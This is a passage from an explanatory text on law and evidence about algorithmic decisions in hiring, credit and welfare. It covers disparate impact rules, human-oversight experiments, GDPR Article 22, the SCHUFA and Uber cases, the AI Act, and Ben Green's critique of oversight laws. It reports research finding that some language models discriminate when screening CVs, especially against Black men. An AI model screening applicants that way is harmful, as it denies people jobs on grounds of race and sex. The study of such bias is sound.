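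The company in *Griggs* had applied the same pass mark to everyone, so its procedure was impartial, a quality Daston distinguishes from accuracy. Under the ruling, impartiality was not enough if a test produced unequal results. The employer also had to prove that the test measured something the job required.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These contain a rule of thumb for deciding when results are unequal enough to matter:

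impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In this invented example, the test fails:

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60 | 50% | 1.00 |
| B | 80 | 28 | 35% | 0.70 |

If four more people in group B had passed, its selection rate would have been 40 percent and its ratio exactly 0.80. The employer could achieve that by lowering the pass mark slightly, without making the test better at predicting job performance.

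The rule also doesn't account for the number of applicants. If five of ten people in one group pass and three of ten in another, the ratio is 0.6, but two people account for the whole difference. If 5,000 of 10,000 people in one group pass and 4,200 of 10,000 in the other, the ratio is an acceptable 0.84, although a gap that size is almost certainly not due to chance. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance.

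A low ratio does not by itself make a test illegal. Under a 1991 law, an applicant who sues must first show that a particular practice causes the unequal result. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has a less unequal result and that the employer refuses to adopt.

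Employers usually meet the second requirement with a validation study, which may compare test scores with later performance or show that the test reproduces important parts of the work. The guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for the first kind of study alone. Abandoning the test may be easier, but that can also be illegal. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates, since it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable.

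### Federal enforcement in 2026

The Trump administration has largely stopped enforcing these rules. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14281 directed the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work. These claims are based on unequal results and don't require proof of intent. The agency then decided to stop investigating them, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that may contain biases.

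The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid being sued. It treats aptitude tests and other selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", so only an irrational or arbitrary practice could create liability.

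This presumption resembles the one that protected Horizon's figures in English courts. Under the Justice Department's interpretation, an applicant would have to show that a test had no plausible connection with the job, even though the employer holds the scores and performance records.

Former leaders of the enforcement agencies dispute the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has never found the two kinds of discrimination claim incompatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. The opinion cannot repeal the 1991 law or overrule *Griggs*. Workers can still bring their own lawsuits, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep checking their results. Experts interviewed in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance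 'Gray Area'* (2026) gave similar advice about validation studies.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. In December the commission voted 2–1 to end a 1966 rule requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex (Hsu 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The agency had used those reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. An applicant who suspects a test is discriminatory must now rely more on a private lawyer or a state agency, and will have less data to start from.

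### Managers who override a job test

Whether a test predicts performance matters to employers as well as courts. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied 15 companies that introduced the same kind of test for low-skilled service jobs comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants completed an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm rated 48 percent of them green, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire lower-rated applicants.

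The companies cared about how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. They introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer.

To measure how often managers went against the test, the researchers counted every case in which a manager hired an applicant and left a better-rated one unhired:

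exception rate = better-rated applicants passed over ÷ the most that could have been passed over

Suppose ten applicants are green, five yellow and five red, and a manager hires three greens and one yellow. Choosing the yellow applicant over the seven remaining greens counts as seven exceptions. Hiring four reds would have produced the maximum of 60 exceptions, so the exception rate is 7 ÷ 60, or about 12 percent. The actual average was 22 percent.

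Managers who made more exceptions to the test results hired people who left sooner. In data on 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time, even compared with colleagues at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

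Some well-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over got a job there in a later month, so they could be compared more directly with the applicants chosen first. Compared with the reds chosen ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer and passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows chosen first was only about 4 percent and could have been due to chance.

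Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. A more serious problem is that they had no data on job offers. If a green applicant declined an offer and a yellow one accepted, the manager would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The results held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation.

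The study supports following the score in these jobs, much as the mid-Atlantic bail study did for most judges. It doesn't show whether managers were prejudiced or merely overconfident. The personnel managers usually did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A manager's impression may be more useful in skilled work that depends on teams. A worker who leaves early costs the employer money but may have found a better job.

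### Recommendations that favour one race

A score that predicts well on average can still be unfair to some groups. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulated CV screening by language models and found significant discrimination by some systems, especially against Black men. Employers often answer that a recruiter makes the final choice. Two experiments tested whether the person making that choice would correct the bias.

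In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform and got usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two belonged to the same other racial group, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Other people had judged the four qualified candidates' work histories to be about equally good. Because participants had to choose three candidates, they normally chose two from one group and one from the other.

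The table shows how often they chose both white candidates and only one of the others.

| Candidates the tool recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| One white, one non-white | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Both white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Both non-white candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Participants also followed milder biases, which the researchers based on the behaviour of real language models. In the high-status jobs, a tool that favoured white candidates about 74 percent of the time led participants to favour them 75 percent of the time.

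These effects are very large, but the design made them likely. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie, and nobody paid them for choosing well. Anyone who accepted both recommended candidates ended up choosing a majority from the favoured group. No single set of CVs contained clear evidence that the tool was wrong, because its bias would show only over many decisions. But real recruiters also face near-ties, and a biased tool could change the outcome in thousands of them without any one choice looking unreasonable.

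The tool influenced even participants who said its recommendations had not been important to them. Among this group, the share choosing mostly white candidates changed by an average of 49 percentage points when the tool's bias ran against racial stereotypes, but by only 4 points when the bias matched them. People are therefore poor judges of how much a recommendation influenced them, which is also a reason to doubt the Loomis judge's assurance that COMPAS had made no difference.

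Taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing shifted some participants' choices away from stereotypes by about 13 percent. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in training. The evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### Professionals with a fair or a biased tool

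*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants. The personnel professionals were hiring for a short arithmetic task that the applicants had already done, and they earned more if the applicant they chose had completed more sums.

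One group decided without a tool. Another saw grades from a "generic" tool that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. A third saw grades from a "fair" tool that ignored both. The researchers told participants which tool they had, and warned those with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow the generic tool, which was discriminatory, than the fair one. Without a tool, they had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair tool. With the generic tool, they favoured men and also discriminated against Italian applicants. Human oversight therefore failed to remove the generic tool's bias, and the fair tool reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

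Yet these professionals did not follow either tool closely. Even when the tool graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Evidently, people can reject most of a tool's advice and still pick up some of its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many choices.

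The participants' own preferences influenced their decisions about equally whether they had a fair tool, a generic tool or no tool. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when to override a recommendation. An employer that wants its recruiters to correct a biased tool probably has to tell them so and show them what the bias looks like.

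The results of the two experiments differ partly because the professionals had money at stake and saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, so they had their own reasons to prefer someone. The online participants had to choose among candidates of equal quality, so even a weak reason to trust the tool could decide their choice.

### Two scores for the same student

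University admissions resemble hiring, since reviewers sort many applications for few places. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) changed the scores shown to real reviewers without deliberately giving anyone a bad one. For a selective American university, they built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10, one trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants.

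During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, reviewers saw one of two models' scores, chosen at random, for each of 19,545 applicants. If reviewers deferred to the score, applicants should have been admitted more often when the higher of their two scores appeared. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects.

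The result rules out an increase of much more than one percentage point. Only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so a one-point increase would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out strong deference but not a modest influence.

Reviewers had good reasons to look beyond the score. They had essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used a score as a cut-off and presented it as a rough guide to where to focus. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether reviewers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences, and they did not test which features of the process mattered. Their finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that experts defer to any number they see, especially as these reviewers were under pressure from rising numbers of applications.

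### Why rejected applicants rarely object

Griggs and his co-workers knew about the tests, worked at the same plant and could see who held the better jobs. Someone who applies online usually gets a short rejection message with no score and no information about the other applicants. That person would need the employer's figures on all applicants to calculate an impact ratio. A rejected applicant also has little to gain from a dispute over one job and can apply elsewhere.

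New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Before using an automated tool for hiring or promotion, an employer must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit need not cover age or disability.

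The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A company whose recruiters look at a score along with a CV and an interview can decide that the score counts for less than the interview, so the law doesn't apply. Nobody outside the company can easily check this, and the experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that the recruiters may not know how much weight they give the score.

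For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, so the missing documents don't prove that they broke the law. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to conclude that a human was making the decisions and publish nothing.

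The city relied heavily on complaints to find violations, but an applicant who never received a notice would be unlikely to know to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

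### Suing the company that makes the software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received only rejections. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He could not see how the software had assessed him, so the timing was part of his evidence that no person had read the application.

Mobley sued Workday in 2023 rather than each employer. Workday replied that its customers control their own hiring decisions. In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco allowed the case to continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make it liable as their agent. In May 2025 she let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age-discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software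 during the relevant period.

None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. But they allow people who applied to different employers to challenge the same system together, as the subpostmasters did with Horizon. A victory over Workday could affect all its customers, rather than just one employer's settings. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion expressly leaves age discrimination aside, so its reasoning does not apply to this claim.

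Since 1 October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have covered any automated system that makes a decision or "facilitates" a human one. The rules therefore still apply to a score when a recruiter gives final approval, which makes it harder for employers to avoid responsibility by pointing to a human decision-maker. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, so a rejected applicant's lawyer can examine it. A court may also consider whether the employer tested the system for bias and how it responded to the results.

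A separate set of Californian privacy rules, which larger businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, addresses applicants' ignorance more directly. Businesses must tell applicants before using automated technology for a hiring decision and explain on request how it reached its result. Applicants can also opt out in some cases. These duties apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so employers again have a reason to say that a person decides. But the rules count a person as deciding only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves a ranked list without opening the applications would not meet that standard.

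## Laws that require a human to decide

European law, like California's new privacy rules, treats decisions that a computer makes alone differently from those in which a person takes a real part. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this distinction to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU adopted a broader version in a 1995 directive. The current rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018.

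### The word "solely"

Article 22 covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the loss of a benefit or the refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

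Article 22 of the GDPR still applies when a clerk approves each of the computer's refusals with one click, according to guidelines Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2017. Read literally, the article would not apply because a human took part, but the guidelines require that involvement to be meaningful.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, points out that human review has two legal functions. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is one of the safeguards people are owed when a decision is solely automated. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a reviewer before the decision, since they may then avoid the stricter rules.

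The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) advised that public bodies do not need a specific law to use software to select people for checks, provided that staff then assess each case with "meaningful human intervention". The public body must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand. The Dutch childcare benefits office could have claimed to meet the first condition, but its reviewers did not know why the model had picked a family, so it is doubtful that their intervention was meaningful.

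### When the score is the decision

The German credit agency SCHUFA sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company would not disclose the details, and argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. A lender cannot explain a score that another company calculates by a secret method, so if Article 22 applied only to the lender's final decision, she could not have obtained an explanation from either SCHUFA or the lender.

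In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at how much the score influenced the outcome, regardless of who formally made the decision, which is close to asking whether the lender deferred to the score.

The ruling is easy to apply to a bank that refuses almost everyone below a certain score, but much harder to apply to an official who reads a score along with a long file. This is because the score's influence is hard to see, even for the official, as the CV-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests.

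A second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned what the person must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the credit company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. It did not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not have been a sufficient explanation. It could instead tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different.

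According to Rijo, a company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to the competent authority or court for review, and cannot just refuse to answer. Eric Loomis had no right to that review when he challenged his COMPAS score in Wisconsin.

### What Uber's deactivations lacked

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR penalty to date, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings and blocked the accounts of drivers it flagged, who immediately lost their income from the platform.

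CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, lists the decisions that broke the rule: temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of these. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber had given drivers too little information about the profiling.

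Uber is appealing the fine. It says the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The company also argues that a human was always involved in permanent deactivations and that few drivers were affected. By its count, low ratings led to 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). That figure is relevant to whether the fine is proportionate, but Article 22 protects each driver regardless of how many were affected.

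The fine gives little guidance on how thorough a review must be, because the authority found no human involvement at all. An earlier case is more informative. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human reviews Uber claimed to have made of its decisions about drivers were only "a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 follows the same approach. Reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case warrants, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

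A right to ask for a human also depends on people knowing about it. In a survey the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right. The rule may become weaker too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

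### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR does little to help a reviewer who is present but overwhelmed or too trusting. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses that problem for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, welfare eligibility and court decisions. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

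The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human decision. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These provisions address the risk that a person who can override a system may not use that power well. But making people aware of a bias does not remove it. In a European Commission experiment, professionals who were warned about a biased tool still followed it as readily as a fair one. The Act does not expressly require an employer or agency to measure whether its overseers catch errors.

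The duties were originally set to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until then, a European job applicant must rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

### Britain's Article 22C and the official who signs

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rule on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by computer alone if they provide safeguards, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the new law had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported.

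Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, a person subject to such a decision must receive information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

Suppose two councils use the same software to assess applications for housing support. In the first, the software rejects an applicant by itself, and she has all the rights in Article 22C. In the second, an official reads the software's recommendation, looks through the file and rejects a similar applicant. The second applicant can still use any ordinary right of appeal, but he has no right under Article 22C to learn about the decision or challenge it. If the software makes the same mistake in both cases and the official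 misses it, the second applicant is worse off than the first because an official reviewed his file.

An EU court might treat the second council's recommendation as the decision if the official had drawn strongly on it. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

Organisations also misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Britain's data protection regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. They did not realise this or know which safeguards they should have had, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*. Some applicants may therefore not get safeguards that the law clearly grants them.

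### A duty to ask whether the tool works

Huq argues that an older rule of public law can partly fill this gap. In 1976 the House of Lords decided a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council, near Manchester. Newly elected councillors wanted to keep the area's grammar schools, which select their pupils, instead of following an approved plan to replace them. Little time was left before the school year, and teachers were threatening not to help with the selection. The education secretary decided that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to follow the plan.

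The judges ruled against the education secretary. Lord Diplock explained that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

According to Huq, an official who relies heavily on AI has a similar duty to inquire. The official needs to know the facts of the applicant's case and also have grounds for thinking that the system is reliable and suited to the task. The more the official relies on the system, the more the authority should find out about it. For example, a fraud team that stopped payments because of a computer's warnings would need some idea of how often those warnings were wrong.

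This would make the authority responsible for checking the tool, which an individual caseworker can rarely do. But British judges let the authority make most of the decisions about what to investigate. Even if further checks would have been sensible, judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests that courts may need to review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, since officials who depend on a system need evidence of its reliability to make a rational decision.

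Applicants would also find the duty difficult to use. They would have to discover that AI had influenced the decision and then bring a court case, while the authority held the evidence about its own inquiries. The duty might do more good before a decision, if an authority's lawyers insisted on seeing test results because they expected a judge to ask for them.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in its September 2026 report on AI that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thinks a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view.

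The committee recommended prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory body to oversee them. These remain recommendations to the government. Prior approval would require an agency to defend its system before asking staff to supervise it.

### Ben Green's argument against human oversight laws

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues more radically that laws should stop relying on human reviewers as the main protection. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

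1. **The policies let governments use risky algorithms because a person will supervise them.** They assume that this person will catch errors and bias and respond to individual circumstances.
2. **People cannot reliably do this.** They often follow bad advice and reject good advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.
3. **The requirement therefore makes flawed tools look safe.** An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the reviewer, while the tool remains as inaccurate or unfair as before.
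4. **It also shifts blame downwards.** When something goes wrong, the agency's leaders and the software company can blame the employee who was supposed to notice.

To support the second step, Green examines the guidelines' criteria for meaningful oversight. Reviewers must be able to override the algorithm, but judges in several American jurisdictions already had that power and often used it to detain people the tool had recommended for release. Reviewers must understand the algorithm, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Reviewers must also weigh all the relevant information, but a risk score can lead them to give risk more weight without noticing.

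He also thinks the task is unreasonable. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

For the fourth step, Green describes the arrest of an innocent Black man in Detroit after a false match by facial recognition software. The software companies blamed the police investigation. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

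The second step is too sweeping a claim about people. Green mentions the Allegheny screeners as an exception, and later research has added the Dane County judge, though most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than their algorithm. People's ability to oversee a tool seems to vary between offices, so a law that assumes they can is still badly designed.

The third step is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. Green shows that courts and agencies cited human oversight when they defended their tools, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *Loomis*. He cannot show how many of those tools they would have abandoned without that argument.

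One of his objections would still apply even if reviewers became excellent. Some uses of an algorithm may be unjust no matter how accurate it is, and good supervision would make those uses harder to oppose. For instance, critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance as well as the false matches.

Green also sees a problem with judging oversight by override rates. Some European guidance suggests treating a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. But he argues that an agency that expects its tool to need frequent correction should improve the tool or stop using it. Reviewers of a very accurate tool should agree with it most of the time, so requiring a minimum number of overrides could encourage unnecessary ones.

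### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes that an agency justify both the algorithm and its human supervision before using either, rather than remove reviewers and let the algorithm decide alone. The agency would first consider whether the use is acceptable at all, and some uses would be banned. It would then assess how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, based on transparent tests for that task.

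| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly or fully decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary volunteers, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the tool. Once the tool was in use, the agency would monitor how staff used it, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

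The agency would have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since a 2018 ordinance. A city department must report on the technology's uses and effects, discuss the report at a public meeting and get the city council's consent.

This would make it harder to blame a junior employee later, because the agency's leaders would have stated in writing that the employee could do the job. It would also expose the flaws in a proposal like Robodebt, because officials would have to publish how often income averaging gave the right answer.

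One reply to Green is that he defines the reviewer's job too narrowly. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which Crick discusses, Rebecca Crootof and colleagues write that besides correcting errors, a person may give reasons for a decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down or deal with those affected. A caseworker who never improves on the algorithm's accuracy might still be worth having because a claimant can talk to her. But the law would then have to state that purpose, and the agency could not cite her presence as proof that somebody catches the mistakes.

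Johann Laux gives a different answer in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), focusing on the institution around reviewers, including its incentives and the competence and information it provides. His approach is compatible with much of Green's proposal, but he is more hopeful about what reviewers could achieve in a better-designed institution. The Allegheny screeners, who had their own information about each family, are some evidence for his view.

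Testing before adoption has limits too. The new bias in Amsterdam's retrained welfare model became apparent only when the city tried it on real applicants. Kentucky's judges changed their use of risk scores over several years, a change that a short laboratory study would not have revealed. Continued monitoring could catch such changes, but it helps only if the agency is willing to withdraw a tool it has already paid for.

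Green's burden of proof also favours the existing way of deciding. An agency would have to produce evidence for an algorithm but not for the staff who might use it, even though they may be inconsistent or biased. He replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform human decisions in other ways.

Public approval may be the weakest part of the proposal when the people affected are unpopular. A majority might approve a harsh system for finding welfare fraud. Publishing the evidence would still help, because claimants' lawyers could use it in court.

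### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's data protection law restricts solely automated decisions by default, much like the GDPR. But the country's best-known dispute over automated welfare was mainly about the constitutional right to social assistance. It concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic. By January 2025 the grant paid 370 rand a month, roughly $20, to adults with almost no income.

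People had to apply online, and the social security agency then checked them against government databases and looked at the deposits in their bank accounts. Anyone who received more than 624 rand in a month could lose the grant for that month, because the rules defined income very broadly. Suppose a woman's brother sends her 700 rand to buy school shoes for his children. The bank record correctly shows the payment, but she has earned nothing and cannot spend the money on herself.

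A rejected applicant could appeal to a tribunal but could not submit new evidence. The woman could not prove what the 700 rand was for, so even a sympathetic reviewer would have seen the same misleading figure the computer used.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in the High Court in Pretoria. As in the SyRI case, they objected to the system as a whole. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled for them and found that the online-only application, the automated checks, the broad definition of income and the ban on new evidence in appeals were unlawful.

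The government sought leave to appeal. Under South African law, such an application normally suspends the court's order until the appeal process ends, so the agency could keep rejecting people based on their bank records.
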